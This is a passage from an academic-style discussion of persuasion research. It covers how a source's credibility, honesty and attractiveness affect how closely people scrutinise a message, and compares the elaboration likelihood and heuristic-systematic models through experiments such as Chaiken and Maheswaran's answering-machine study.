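In all these experiments, something other than the source fixed the amount of thinking at a high or low level. When other factors don't push thinking to either level, the source can influence how much people think. Moore, Hausknecht and Thamodaran (1986) studied this in *Time compression, response opportunity, and persuasion*, using advertisements sped up electronically to give listeners less time to respond to each claim. In a series of experiments, listeners paid less attention to the compressed advertisements and had fewer thoughts about the claims. Message quality then had less effect on their attitudes to the brand, and source credibility had more.

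Persuasion researchers usually cite this work's comparison of three speeds. At normal speed, listeners could easily follow the claims and judged the product mainly by how good those claims were, so the source's credibility mattered little. At the fastest speed, they couldn't evaluate the claims well, and credibility raised their opinion of the product as a cue would. At the intermediate speed, they could keep up if they made an effort, and a credible source widened the difference in effect between strong and weak claims.

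The result at the intermediate speed makes sense if listeners were deciding whether the advertisement was worth the effort, because a credible source gave them a reason to think it was. At normal speed they didn't need a reason, because listening was easy, and at the fastest speed a reason wouldn't have helped. The same source can therefore affect the same audience in three different ways depending on the speed of the advertisement, and an experimenter who tests only one speed will find only one of them.

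At least one part of this demonstration may not be robust. In *The Effects of Time Compressed Advertising on Brand Attitude Judgments*, Hausknecht (1986) repeated an earlier comparison of three theories of time compression after correcting possible flaws in its design. He again found that compression interferes with how people process the message, but he did not find the increase in attention to cues outside the message that the earlier study had reported. If that study was his own work with Moore, as seems likely, the best-supported conclusion is that speed makes arguments matter less. It is less certain that speed makes the source matter more.

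Other experiments give the most support to the claim that people attend more closely to a message when its source is credible. *Field Dependence and Attitude Change* (Heesacker, Petty and Cacioppo, 1983) examines a trait called field dependence. In tests of perception, people with this trait find it hard to pick out a figure from its surroundings, and psychologists have suggested that they also find it hard to pick out the important content of a message. The experimenters gave students strong or weak arguments from a source of high or low credibility. Field-independent students distinguished strong arguments from weak ones whoever the source was, but field-dependent students did so mainly when the source was credible.

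A variable's effect on scrutiny may not show up in some of the audience. The field-independent students were going to examine the arguments anyway, so a more credible source couldn't increase their scrutiny much. An experimenter who tested only them would conclude that credibility doesn't affect how much people think.

Puckett, Petty and their colleagues (1983) found a similar pattern with a source's attractiveness, in a study of stereotypes about age and appearance. Students agreed more with an attractive author than with an unattractive one when the arguments were strong, and less when they were weak. If attractiveness had been only a cue, it would have helped the weak essay too. The students may have read more closely because they were more willing to give an attractive person their attention. They probably weren't expecting better information, since being attractive doesn't make an author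 more likely to be right. So an expert's effect on scrutiny need not depend on what people believe about expertise. Someone with weak arguments may do better with a less attractive spokesman.

### When trust makes people listen less closely

A credible source can also lead people to examine a message less closely. If they can be confident that the speaker is telling the truth, they can form a correct attitude with almost no effort by accepting what he says, but otherwise they have to check it.

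Priester and Petty (1995) tested this reasoning in *Source Attributions and Persuasion*. In a preliminary study, they found that honesty was the source characteristic people most closely associated with an accurate message. They then varied how honest the source seemed in three experiments, either by telling participants about his past honesty or by having him take a position they did or didn't expect. In all three, people with a low need for cognition, who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, scrutinised the message less when they believed the source was honest. People with a high need for cognition scrutinised the message to the same extent whoever it came from.

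The third experiment used a speaker who argued against his own interests, as a politician does when he calls for stricter environmental laws in front of factory owners. Participants trusted this speaker more than one who took the expected side, and the quality of his arguments affected their attitudes less. Petty and Cacioppo classify agreement based on this kind of trust as peripheral persuasion. Priester and Petty found that such trust also reduces the attention people pay to the arguments, so a weak case can escape criticism.

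Priester and Petty found that among people with a low need for cognition, attitudes depended less on the quality of the arguments when the source was trusted. These people may still have read the message, but quickly and fairly uncritically. The finding also doesn't by itself show that trust made anyone agree more. Trust probably also served as a cue to agree, but that is a separate effect.

Moore's listeners and Heesacker's field-dependent students paid more attention to a credible source, while Priester and Petty's participants paid less attention to an honest one. Part of the reason may be that credibility combines expertise, which means being in a position to know, with honesty, which means saying what one knows. Listeners have reason to expect something worth hearing from an expert, but the expert may still have a motive to mislead. They have less need to check for deception when they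 know a speaker is honest. This plausibly reconciles the results, but it would be risky to treat it as a rule, because an honest speaker can be mistaken and some people surely trust an expert's name enough to stop reading. In the exam experiment, the students with a distant exam distinguished strong from weak arguments slightly less when the source was the commission.

### What decides the direction

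The fourth postulate allows a variable to increase scrutiny or reduce it, so someone who observes either effect can call it an example of the postulate. Predicting which will happen requires a further assumption about what the audience infers from the source.

Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2001), in *Individual Versus Group Interest Violation*, worked out such an assumption for sources who take unexpected positions. They started from conflicting findings. Priester and Petty had found that an unexpected position reduced scrutiny, but several other experiments had found that people think harder when something contradicts their expectations. For instance, people expect most others to agree with them, and they scrutinise a message more closely when they learn that most disagree.

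Petty, Fleming and colleagues noticed that in the experiments showing reduced scrutiny, the surprising speaker had always acted against his personal interests. The audience can readily explain this by concluding that he is honest. If he acts against his group's interests instead, some people may admire him for being unbiased, while others may think him disloyal. The audience would then be surprised but have no clear reason to trust him more, so the researchers predicted that people would look at the arguments more closely.

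The researchers checked the assumption about trust before they tested the prediction about scrutiny. Sixty-six students at Ohio State University read the opening of a letter, supposedly from another university's files, about who should receive a scholarship. In one version, the writer, a finalist, recommended either himself or a rival. In the other, he recommended either minority students, a group he belonged to, or the children of alumni, a group he didn't belong to. The letter gave no supporting arguments. Students then rated their surprise and their trust in the writer on scales from −3 to +3.

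| Writer's recommendation | Surprise | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Himself | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| A rival | 2.13 | 1.86 |
| His own group | −1.26 | 1.36 |
| Another group | 1.56 | 0.87 |

Both unexpected recommendations surprised the students, but only the one that went against the writer's personal interests made them trust him more. When students explained his choice in their own words, about 39 per cent of those who saw him recommend a rival described him as selfless or something similar. Nobody mentioned selfishness or selflessness when the choice was between groups. Students trusted the writer who recommended another group slightly less, but the difference was not statistically reliable. In a further study with 48 people, some of the writers were white children of alumni, so each group was the expected choice for some writers and the unexpected choice for others. The unexpected choice again surprised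 people but left trust almost unchanged (1.42 against 1.38).

The main experiment had 288 students, all white and none the children of alumni, so they had no personal stake in the dispute. They read an article proposing that one of two groups of students at the University of Iowa get free tuition in return for two years of service to the university. The writer belonged either to the group that would benefit or to the other group. Each message used either strong or weak arguments. One strong argument was that the money saved would help recruit outstanding professors and Nobel Prize winners. In the weak version, the money could be spent on paint, mowing equipment and shrubbery.

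Students rated the programme on 9-point scales. When the writer favoured his own group, strong arguments produced an average of 5.04 and weak ones 4.83, a difference too small to be reliable. When he unexpectedly favoured the other group, the averages were 5.94 and 4.65. As in Priester and Petty's experiments, the people who responded to the source were those with a low need for cognition:

| Students | Writer's position | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Gap |
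|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low need for cognition | Expected | 5.00 | 5.35 | −0.35 |
| Low need for cognition | Unexpected | 6.07 | 4.45 | 1.62 |
| High need for cognition | Expected | 5.08 | 4.32 | 0.76 |
| High need for cognition | Unexpected | 5.80 | 4.84 | 0.96 |

Petty, Fleming and colleagues predicted the direction of the effect, and the prediction was fairly risky because previous research on unexpected positions suggested less scrutiny. They used ratings from other students to argue that their case was different, and they found more scrutiny. Priester and Petty likewise derived their hypothesis from existing theory. Predicting the direction first is much better than running an experiment to see which way the gap moves and then choosing the half of the postulate that matches.

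The explanation for this result is less secure. The researchers measured surprise and trust in one set of studies and scrutiny in another, so they couldn't test whether surprise accounted for the effect on scrutiny. They also acknowledge that they didn't compare personal and group interest in a single experiment on scrutiny. They believe that when a source is both surprising and trustworthy, trust outweighs surprise and people read less closely. This summarises the results of the separate experiments, but it doesn't follow from the model or specify how much trust would outweigh a very big surprise.

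Unexpectedly, students liked the programme more overall when the Black writer supported tuition breaks for the children of alumni than when he supported them for minority students (5.62 against 4.75). The white writer's choice made no such difference. Something besides the amount of scrutiny must have affected attitudes, perhaps the students' reaction to who would benefit. But the widening of the gap between strong and weak arguments did not depend on which writer the students read about.

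In practice, the effect of a source seems to depend mainly on what the audience can conclude from it about the accuracy of the message. People can stop checking if a fact about the source reassures them, but they have a reason to continue if it surprises them without reassuring them, or suggests that the message is unusually worth hearing. The same fact can have either effect, depending on the setting. In a culture where people expect self-sacrifice, a speaker who acts against his own interests will neither surprise anyone nor earn much extra trust. Other surprising combinations may also matter, such as an expert who sounds unsure. Ziegler, Diehl and Ruther (2002), in *Multiple Source Characteristics and Persuasion*, tested whether people scrutinise a message more when two characteristics of its source don't seem to go together.

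The experiments on trust don't fully settle whether the physician in the cereal advertisement makes a shopper read more closely or less. They suggest she will read less closely if she dislikes effortful thinking and has no reason to doubt the doctor's honesty, but she loses that reassurance if she suspects that the manufacturer paid him. An investigator would need to find out which of these beliefs is common among shoppers, preferably from a separate group, before predicting how the physician will affect their reading.

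### How scrutiny changes agreement

Closer reading makes strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less persuasive. The tuition experiment showed this pattern among students with a low need for cognition. The writer's unexpected position raised their agreement by 1.07 when his arguments were strong and lowered it by 0.90 when they were weak, so the average effect across both messages was less than 0.1.

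Real sources often have more than one effect. A trusted speaker may reduce scrutiny and also serve as a cue for people who have stopped scrutinising. The illustrative equation from the previous section can combine these effects. Suppose that people initially base 40 per cent of their judgment on careful thinking (e0 = 0.4), that the arguments have the same weight as before (q = 4), and that the source has a weight of 2 as a cue. Suppose also that the source either raises or lowers the share of careful thinking by 0.3.

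| Effect of the source on thinking | Strong arguments | Ambiguous arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises it | 1.6 → 3.4 | 0 → 0.6 | −1.6 → −2.2 |
| Lowers it | 1.6 → 2.2 | 0 → 1.8 | −1.6 → 1.4 |

A source who makes people think more helps a strong case most, adding 1.8 to agreement. A source who makes them think less adds only 0.6 to agreement with a strong case but 3.0 with a weak one, because people overlook the faults in the arguments and are also drawn by the source. In the short run, a reputation for honesty therefore helps most when the case is weak. In the distant-exam half of the 1981 experiment, the expert also helped weak arguments more than strong ones, although that difference may have been due to chance.

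However, a source who raises scrutiny doesn't always reduce agreement with a weak message. In this example, closer reading lowers agreement with the weak message by 1.2, and the source's remaining influence as a cue raises it by 0.6. If the source had a weight of 4 as a cue instead of 2, the two effects would cancel out, and with any greater weight, agreement with the weak message would rise. A very prestigious expert can thus draw attention to a poor argument and still increase agreement with it. An investigator who saw agreement rise for both strong and weak messages might then mistake the expert for a simple cue. The sign that the expert had also increased scrutiny would be a much larger rise for the strong message, 2.4 in this case, than for the weak one, where agreement would stay the same or rise only slightly.

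Most messages outside the laboratory mix good and bad arguments. Someone who reads one more closely will notice more of both, and the effect on her attitude will depend on which she finds more important. To predict this effect, an investigator can pretest the whole message on a few people from the same audience. A source who encourages close reading should help if their thoughts are mainly favourable, but may well do worse than an unknown source if they are mainly unfavourable.

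## Telling evidence from bias when people think hard

An expert's name can't make someone who is already reading closely read much more closely, and it should have little effect on her as a shortcut. In the senior-exam experiment, the expert source raised agreement by only about 0.1 among students who might have to sit the exam. But other experiments have found that careful readers do respond to the source. They may treat it as evidence, or it may bias how they read the rest of the evidence or change how much they trust the thoughts they have already had.

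Cues such as the source of a message usually lose influence when people think hard about the arguments. *Persuasion by a Single Route* (Kruglanski and Thompson, 1999), which argues for a rival theory with only one process of persuasion, reviews four explanations that Petty offered for this in 1994. Readers who are busy with the arguments may no longer have the source in mind when they give their opinion. The arguments may outweigh or undercut the source's initial effect. Thinking about something tends to make people's attitudes to it more extreme, so a source that gets little thought may get only a lukewarm evaluation. Or readers may remember the source but give it little weight because they don't consider it relevant.

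Reminding careful readers of the source just before they rate the proposal should restore its effect if they have forgotten it, but should make no difference if they consider it irrelevant. A source that is relevant to the question should keep its influence however hard they think. In the model's terms, such a source would serve as an argument.

### The source as evidence

Kruglanski and Thompson illustrate the argument role with an attractive woman who advertises a beauty product. A careful reader may treat her looks as evidence about the product, because using it may have contributed to them. The evidence is weak, since the manufacturer presumably chose her for her looks, but a reader who relies on it is still using her appearance as an argument in the model's sense.

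Sharon Shavitt and colleagues (1994) found that an endorser's attractiveness influenced motivated readers only when attractiveness was relevant to the product advertised. A cue should lose its effect on motivated readers whether or not it is relevant, so attractiveness was probably not acting as a cue. It is also unlikely to have worked by putting readers in a good mood, because that should have helped any advertisement.

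However, some kinds of bias also depend on relevance. Suppose an advertisement for face cream shows a model with perfect skin and promises "visibly smoother" skin. One reader thinks the cream works for the model and counts this as a reason to buy it. Another doesn't consider the model's skin a reason to buy the cream, but seeing it leads her to take "visibly smoother" to mean a dramatic change. Neither would have responded this way to the same face in an advertisement for car insurance. Varying relevance therefore distinguishes an argument from a cue much better than from a bias.

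The thoughts people list can help distinguish evidence from bias. A reader who treats the attractive model as evidence should write something about the model, while a reader whose thinking is biased by the model should write something favourable about the claim. Sorting thoughts only by how favourable they are will miss this difference, so investigators should also record what each thought is about. Even then, people may use the model as a reason without mentioning it, perhaps because it seems too obvious to write down or because they don't want to admit that looks influenced them.

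### A neighbouring theory

Much of the evidence on bias comes from research on the heuristic-systematic model, which Shelly Chaiken developed independently at about the same time as Petty and Cacioppo developed theirs. *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken and Ledgerwood, 2015) describes the model's two modes of thinking. In systematic processing, people try to understand all the available information thoroughly. In heuristic processing, they notice something easy to take in, such as a speaker's credentials, and apply a learned rule, such as "experts know best" or "consensus implies correctness".

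The two modes roughly correspond to the central and peripheral routes, but the boundary is slightly different. Systematic processing includes careful thought about the speaker and the causes of his behaviour. Petty and Cacioppo would assign some of that thought, such as working out that the speaker must be honest, to the peripheral route.

The heuristic-systematic model explains how much a person thinks by the gap between how confident she is in her judgment and how confident she wants to be. The desired level is called the sufficiency threshold. She prefers to spend as little effort as possible, so she tries heuristics first. She turns to systematic processing only if heuristics leave her below the threshold and she is able to think more.

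Suppose a shopper wants to be 60 per cent sure that a toaster is good, and a magazine's recommendation makes her 65 per cent sure. She has no reason to read the specifications. If she is buying it for a café and wants to be 90 per cent sure, the recommendation leaves her 25 points short, so she reads the specifications. She still knows what the magazine recommended when she reads them, so the theory allows for the recommendation to affect her final judgment.

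Chaiken and her colleagues proposed three ways in which heuristic and systematic processing can combine. In attenuation, systematic processing turns up information that contradicts the heuristic and overrides it. In additivity, both modes support the same conclusion, and each contributes separately to the attitude. In the third, which they call the bias hypothesis, the heuristic leads people to expect good or bad arguments, which affects how they interpret them.

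Motivation may even strengthen a heuristic's effect. According to the theory, someone with a lot at stake may look harder for cues as well as for arguments. Kruglanski and Thompson cite a 1988 study by Sorrentino and colleagues that looked at people high in certainty orientation, roughly a preference for what is already clear over working through what is uncertain. Expertise influenced these people more when personal relevance was high than when it was low, the reverse of the trend in the senior-exam experiment. An investigator therefore can't assume that raising the stakes will weaken a source's effect on everyone.

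### An answering machine and two sources

Chaiken and Maheswaran tested all three combinations in *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* (1994). They asked participants to judge a new telephone answering machine, the XT-100, which nobody could already have an opinion about.

Some participants were told that they were in a small group of respondents, their views would count heavily and the machine would be distributed in their area. The others were told that they were in a large group, individual opinions were unimportant and the machine would be distributed elsewhere. These instructions set how important the task was, and so how hard participants thought, before the source appeared.

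Everyone then read a favourable description of the machine, either from *Consumer Reports*, a magazine that tests products, or from a promotional pamphlet by the discount chain Kmart. The arguments were strong, weak or an ambiguous mixture of the two. Combining two levels of importance, two sources and three kinds of message gave twelve groups. Participants rated the machine and listed their thoughts about the description.

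| Importance | Message | What moved attitudes | How it did so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Strong, weak or ambiguous | The source | Directly, without a change in thoughts about the machine |
| High | Clear, and at odds with the source | The arguments | Through thoughts about the machine |
| High | Clear, and in line with the source | The arguments and the source | The arguments through thoughts, the source directly |
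| High | Ambiguous | The source, along with careful thinking | Partly through thoughts, partly directly |

When the task was unimportant, the source again acted as a cue. Participants liked the machine more if the description came from *Consumer Reports*, however good or bad the arguments were. When the task was important and the message was clearly strong or clearly weak, strong arguments produced more favourable attitudes than weak ones, and participants' thoughts about the machine accounted for the difference.

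The new result was that participants who thought hard about the ambiguous message had more favourable thoughts about the machine if they believed the message came from *Consumer Reports* than if they believed it came from Kmart, although both groups had read the same description. These thoughts accounted for part of the source's effect on attitudes. The source also affected attitudes directly, as it had when the task was unimportant.

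The difference appeared in participants' thoughts. Attitudes alone would not have revealed it, because the credible source raised liking for the ambiguously described machine at both levels of importance.

Participants may have first decided that a machine praised by *Consumer Reports* was good and then written down thoughts to justify that decision. But if people generally did that, thoughts should also have mediated the source's effect when the task was unimportant, and they didn't. This result doesn't fully rule out the explanation, because people who had been told that their opinions didn't matter may not have bothered to justify them.

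It is also unclear what readers did with the ambiguous message. Chaiken and Maheswaran's message was ambiguous because it mixed good arguments with bad ones, whereas "high in fibre" in the cereal advertisement is vague. A reader could favour the machine without misreading any claim, by dwelling on the good arguments and passing over the bad ones. Both this and a favourable reading of a vague claim are biased processing in the model's sense, but the remedies would differ. Clearer wording would help with vague claims, while a reader who dwells on the good arguments needs a reason to weigh the bad ones.

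Because the experiment compared only two sources, it also can't show how much of the bias came from trust in the magazine and how much from suspicion of the shop. Chaiken and Ledgerwood write that credibility biases thoughts in a positive direction and lack of credibility biases them in a negative one. A group that read the description without any source would have made it possible to measure each effect.

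### Clear evidence, no evidence and unwelcome evidence

If a source biases careful readers only when arguments are ambiguous, it should have little effect on how they judge clear ones. Reimer and colleagues' study of perceived expertise offers a test of this prediction. Their 97 psychology students at the University of Basel read an article that proposed reducing the compulsory credits in biological psychology. Its author was either a 25-year-old psychology student finishing his master's degree or a 22-year-old chemistry student at an earlier stage of his studies.

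The students rated how good the arguments were on a scale from −4 to +4. For the strong arguments, the average was 1.86 with the more expert author and 1.79 with the less expert one. For the weak arguments, it was −2.58 and −2.44. The author's expertise made practically no difference to these ratings, as the bias hypothesis predicts for clear arguments. But both authors were students, and a professor might have had more effect. The study also had no ambiguous message, so it can't show whether the author's expertise would have biased how students judged one.

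At the other extreme, a message may contain no arguments at all. Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe an experiment by Darke and colleagues (1998) in which students learned only that 80 per cent of students supported, or opposed, a comprehensive exam. When the exam might affect them, their thoughts leaned towards the majority view and influenced their attitudes. When the exam was ten years away, the poll influenced their attitudes directly.

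The experimenters also varied whether the poll covered 10 students or 1,000. Participants with nothing at stake followed the majority whatever the poll's size. Those who might have to sit the exam rightly gave the larger poll more weight. If a student body were evenly divided, a poll of ten would still show at least 80 per cent on one side about 11 per cent of the time, but a poll of a thousand almost never would.

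The careful students were therefore treating the poll partly as evidence and judging its quality. But the poll also biased their thoughts about the exam. The list separates the roles of argument and bias, but a single fact can play both for the same person. An investigator can estimate how much of the effect comes from each role.

Mood, like the source, can bias thinking. Kruglanski and Thompson describe a similar result from Petty, Schumann and colleagues (1993). A good mood affected attitudes directly when people were thinking little, and through more positive thoughts about the message when they were thinking a lot.

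People's aims can have the same effect. Later versions of the heuristic-systematic model added two motives to the wish to be accurate: defending a view one already holds, and making a good impression on others. Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe a 1996 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which participants expected to discuss an issue with a partner whose opinion they knew. They first read stories that prompted them to think about either being accurate or getting along with people, and then read a balanced essay on the issue. Those prompted to get along moved much closer to the partner's opinion, but they listed as many thoughts about the issue as the others, so counting thoughts alone would not have revealed the bias.

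A motive can also change which rule people apply to a source. Chaiken and Ledgerwood suggest that someone defending a cherished belief may think "experts know best" when an expert agrees with her, and "outgroup sources can't be trusted" when the expert doesn't. The same credentials may therefore lead some people in an audience to read a message more favorably and others less favorably, and these effects may cancel out in the average.

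### When the source and the arguments agree

The two theories seem to differ on additivity. In the answering-machine experiment, a credible source added to the effect of strong arguments even among people who were thinking hard. Chaiken and Ledgerwood count this in favour of the heuristic-systematic model because they read the elaboration likelihood model as treating its two routes as mutually exclusive.

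That description is too strict. Petty and Cacioppo put the routes at the ends of a continuum, and Kruglanski and Thompson, summarising the model, say that some "co-occurrence of processes" is likely at most points along it. The model can explain the added effect in two ways. Participants may have been thinking hard but not at the very top of the continuum, so that *Consumer Reports* still had a little effect as a cue. Or they may have weighed the favourable report as evidence about the machine, which it surely is when it comes from a product-testing magazine.

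The theories differ more in how they describe the added effect than in whether they expect it. In the heuristic-systematic model, people still apply a rule about experts while thinking carefully. In the argument role, they assess the expert as part of that careful thinking. Darke's finding about poll size seems to favour the argument role, since careful participants gave the poll weight according to its quality. But Chaiken and Ledgerwood also accept that people can regard some heuristics as more reliable than others, so the finding can fit their theory too.

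Cases where the source and the arguments conflict are more informative. If readers weighed *Consumer Reports* as one more piece of evidence, it should have made them less negative about a machine backed by weak arguments, as it does in the argument row of the illustrative equation. In the experiment, the arguments alone determined attitudes. Chaiken and Maheswaran call this attenuation, and it counts against the simplest version of the argument role, in which a source always adds the same amount.

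A likely explanation is that the arguments change what people think of the source. At Basel, moving from weak to strong arguments raised the author's perceived expertise by about 1.6 points, while moving from the less expert author to the more expert one raised it by only about 0.7. Someone who reads a weak argument in *Consumer Reports* may conclude that the magazine's work was poor this time and give its endorsement little weight as evidence. With strong arguments, the endorsement would keep its weight. If so, an expert source increases careful readers' agreement most when they already have good reasons to agree.

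However, the evidence for additivity may not fully separate the effect of the source from the effect of the arguments. Among participants whose source and arguments agreed, everyone with *Consumer Reports* had strong arguments, and everyone with the Kmart pamphlet had weak ones. A direct effect of the source is the difference in attitudes between these groups that their listed thoughts don't explain. Some of that difference could come from thoughts about the arguments that people had but didn't write down. It is safer to compare the same strong arguments from *Consumer Reports* and from Kmart, because then only the source differs.

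### Confidence in one's own thoughts

So far, the source has affected what people think while they read. After they finish reading, it can also affect their thought confidence, which is how sure they are of the thoughts they had about the message. Two people may both think that a new painkiller sounds safe and fast-acting, but one is sure of this while the other suspects that she has been taken in. The first person should base her attitude on that thought more than the second does.

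Learning about the source afterwards can change how confident a reader is in her conclusion. Suppose she forms a favourable view of the painkiller from impressive figures, and then finds out who supplied them. If it was a medical research agency, she can be more confident in her conclusion. If it was someone with no knowledge of medicine, her conclusion may be reasonable given the figures, but the figures may be wrong. Psychologists call the increase in confidence self-validation, and later work added it to the model as a fifth role.

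Zakary Tormala, Pablo Briñol and Petty (2007) tested whether it matters when people learn how credible a source is. In two experiments, with 90 and 82 students, some learned this before reading the message and others afterwards. Credibility changed which thoughts students had if they learned about it beforehand, as it did for the readers of Chaiken and Maheswaran's ambiguous message. For those who learned about it afterwards, it changed how confident they were in their thoughts.

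The distinction makes sense, since a source that appears at the end can't affect a reading that is already over. But the evidence is thin. In the first experiment, the result for confidence fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Comparing two sources in two orders takes at least four groups, so neither experiment could have had more than about 22 students per group on average. At that size, two groups would have to differ by about 0.85 standard deviations to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. For the same chance of showing that credibility affects confidence more in one order than in the other, the two effects would have to differ by about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large for this kind of research. The two experiments support the prediction about timing, but they can't establish that credibility learned beforehand has no effect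 on confidence.

We can picture the role by multiplying the favourability of a person's thoughts by her confidence in them. The numbers here are invented, as in the earlier equation. Suppose favourable thoughts score 3 and unfavourable ones −3, and readers' confidence in their thoughts is 0.5 after they learn that the source has low credibility and 0.8 after they learn that it has high credibility.

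| Thoughts about the message | Source of low credibility | Source of high credibility | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly favourable | 1.5 | 2.4 | +0.9 |
| Evenly mixed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mostly unfavourable | −1.5 | −2.4 | −0.9 |

A credible source can therefore reduce agreement with a weak message by making people surer of their objections. In two further experiments, learning afterwards that the source was highly credible made people's attitudes more favourable if their thoughts had been mainly positive, and less favourable if their thoughts had been mainly negative.

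An expert who makes people read a message more closely produces the same pattern of attitudes as one who makes them more confident in their thoughts, so an experimenter who looked only at attitudes could easily confuse the two. The order of events usually distinguishes them, because a source that readers learn about after the message can't have increased their attention to it. If the order is unknown, the thoughts that readers list may help. Closer reading should make those thoughts more favourable about strong messages and less favourable about weak ones. Greater confidence shouldn't change the thoughts, but it should make attitudes depend on them more.

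The confusion matters to anyone giving advice. Suppose readers are rejecting a rather poor article signed by a prestigious scientist. If his name at the top is making them read more critically, moving it to the bottom should help. But seeing his name only after they have read the article may make them surer of the faults they found, so the move could replace one problem with the other.

### When a poor source makes objections firmer

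The effect of credibility on confidence may also depend on whether people wanted to hear the message. *Source Credibility and Persuasion* proposes that people who receive a message they agree with are often motivated to confirm their views, and a credible source helps them do so. People who receive an unwelcome message may be motivated to defend their views. A source without credibility is more helpful for that, because it supports their suspicion that the message has no merit.

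Three studies tested this. In the first two, the low-credibility source produced evidence of self-validation when the message was unwelcome and its arguments were weak. In the second, this evidence also appeared among participants who were highly motivated to defend their views. The third study used strong arguments for a position that participants already held. When they were strongly motivated to support that position, the results fit the usual pattern, in which high credibility increases confidence.

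When arguments are weak, thought confidence allows opposite predictions, since either a credible source or one without credibility may make people surer of their objections. The outcome should depend on whether readers are judging the message on its merits or defending themselves from it. An investigator would have to establish beforehand what the audience believes and how much it minds being contradicted. Otherwise, she could attribute either result to thought confidence after seeing it.

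### Separating the three effects

Several changes to an experiment should affect the argument, bias and confidence roles differently. The table lists the effects expected when people think carefully and the source is credible. The last column assumes that readers learn about the source after reading the message and have no strong urge to defend their views.

| Test | Argument | Bias | Thought confidence |
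|---|---|---|---|
| Use clearly strong or weak arguments | Agreement rises, though perhaps less if the arguments are weak | Little effect | Agreement rises with strong arguments and falls with weak ones |
| Use ambiguous arguments | Agreement rises | Agreement rises | Depends on which thoughts each person had |
| Reveal the source after the message | Agreement can still rise | Little effect | The effect appears |
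| Ask people to list their thoughts | Some thoughts give the source as a reason | Thoughts about the claims are more favourable | The same thoughts, held with more confidence |

Revealing the source late is the most useful of these changes for distinguishing evidence from bias. A shopper who learns only at the end that a physician eats the cereal can still count this in the cereal's favour, but she has already decided what "high in fibre" means. If learning about the physician raises her opinion as much at the end as at the beginning, she probably treated his choice as an argument for the cereal. If it raises her opinion only when she learns about him first, it probably biased how she read the claims.

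The test is imperfect because a reader who remembers the claims can reconsider them after learning about the physician and interpret them more kindly. Asking for an opinion immediately after revealing the source leaves less time for this. It is also best to have people list their thoughts before they learn the source, so that it can't influence the list. After revealing the source, the experimenter can ask how confident they are in those thoughts.

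### Correcting for a suspected influence

People sometimes notice that a source may be swaying them and try to correct for it. This is another reason a source can have an unexpected effect on someone who is thinking hard. *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment* (Petty, Wegener and White, 1998) reports two experiments on such correction with likable and dislikable sources.

In the first, the likability of the source affected people's attitudes when they received no special instruction, but not when the experimenters asked them to remove any bias from their judgments. The instruction did not increase the advantage of strong arguments over weak ones, as it should have if it had worked by making people think harder about the message. It therefore seems that people can try to correct a judgment without examining the arguments more closely.

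The second experiment varied how much people were thinking. Among those who were thinking little, the likable source was more persuasive, and people corrected for this when asked to remove bias. Among those who were thinking a lot, likability made no difference without that instruction. But when Petty and colleagues asked them to remove bias, they corrected anyway, which made the dislikable source more persuasive than the likable one.

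A person can't directly observe how much a source has influenced her, so she has to rely on a belief about how much such sources usually influence people. Suppose that likability adds 0.8 to a careless reader's agreement and nothing to a careful reader's, but both believe it has added 0.8. If each subtracts 0.8 to correct for this, the careless reader ends up with no bias, but the careful reader's correction introduces one, leaving her agreement 0.8 lower than it should be.

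People can correct for an influence only if they suspect it, and thinking carefully about a message doesn't necessarily make them suspicious. The people who read the ambiguous description of the XT-100 were highly motivated, yet the source still biased their thoughts. They probably felt that they were just reading about an answering machine. Chaiken and Ledgerwood likewise note that biases from defensive or social motives mostly operate outside awareness, so people generally believe they are being open-minded.

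A warning may make people suspect bias, but it can also have other effects. A Macmillan textbook describes Petty and Cacioppo's (1979) finding that people are less convinced by arguments on an issue they care about if they know beforehand that someone intends to persuade them. They may be adjusting their judgment to remove an influence they suspect, or they may be arguing back as they listen. Arguing back should produce more unfavourable thoughts about the message, while a simple adjustment need not change those thoughts.

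Correction can also look like a loss of confidence or a backlash against experts. If a credible source persuades less than a less credible one, an investigator should check whether this happens with strong arguments as well as weak ones. Greater confidence in one's thoughts should hurt a credible source only when those thoughts are unfavourable. Someone who corrects for the source's supposed influence should be less persuaded by strong arguments too. The investigator could also ask a separate group from the same audience how much they think such a source usually sways people. Overcorrection is most likely when that estimate is high but the source's actual effect, without any warning, is close to zero.

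## Whether the claim can be shown wrong

Someone who chooses a variable's role after seeing the data can explain nearly any result. Critics have pressed this objection since the 1980s.

Counting gives a rough idea of how much freedom the list of roles allows. Suppose an experimenter shows people strong, ambiguous and weak messages, with and without an expert. Agreement with each message can rise, fall or stay the same, which makes 27 possible patterns. The roles acting one at a time can explain six of them:

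- a rise for all three messages (a cue or an argument)
- a rise for the strong message and a fall for the weak one (closer reading, or more confidence in one's thoughts)
- a fall for the strong message and a rise for the weak one (less close reading)
- a rise for the ambiguous message only (bias)
- a fall for all three (overcorrection)
- no change (an expert nobody cares about)

The model can explain four more patterns if the expert can serve as a cue while also changing how closely people read. If the experimenter records only average agreement, the model can accommodate any result, since agreement can only rise, fall or stay the same. But someone who says beforehand that readers will think very little and will trust the expert has committed to one pattern out of 27.

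The model's own wording is open to the complaint that the claim can't be shown wrong. According to Petty and Briñol's *Psychological Processes Underlying Persuasion*, the model postulates that any persuasion variable can influence attitudes by affecting one of the key processes. Petty and Cacioppo conceded in 1986 that they could not give an exhaustive list of cues and of variables that affect processing, because some variables act as cues and also affect processing. So an investigator can't look up the role of expertise and has to derive it from the situation.

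Whether the claim can be shown wrong depends on which version is meant. The weak version is that a variable can play different roles in different situations. No failed experiment could refute this, since the missing role might still appear in another situation, and the experiments on expertise already give it decent support. The strong version ties each role to a level of thinking, and that could turn out to be false. The critics are in effect asking whether the model's strong version is definite enough for an experiment to refute.

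### Stiff's challenge

The communication researcher James Stiff raised an early version of the problem. His Michigan State University dissertation, *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues* (1985), used meta-analysis to review how supporting information affects attitudes, and he published an article under the same title the next year. The article compared the elaboration likelihood model with predictions he drew from Daniel Kahneman's 1973 theory of attention, in which people's capacity expands as a task demands more of them. On this view, a moderately involved listener can attend to the speaker and the arguments together, whereas Stiff took the elaboration likelihood model to imply that listeners use one or the other. In his pooled data, supporting information mattered more as involvement rose, while credibility mattered most at moderate involvement. He thought Kahneman's theory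 explained this pattern better.

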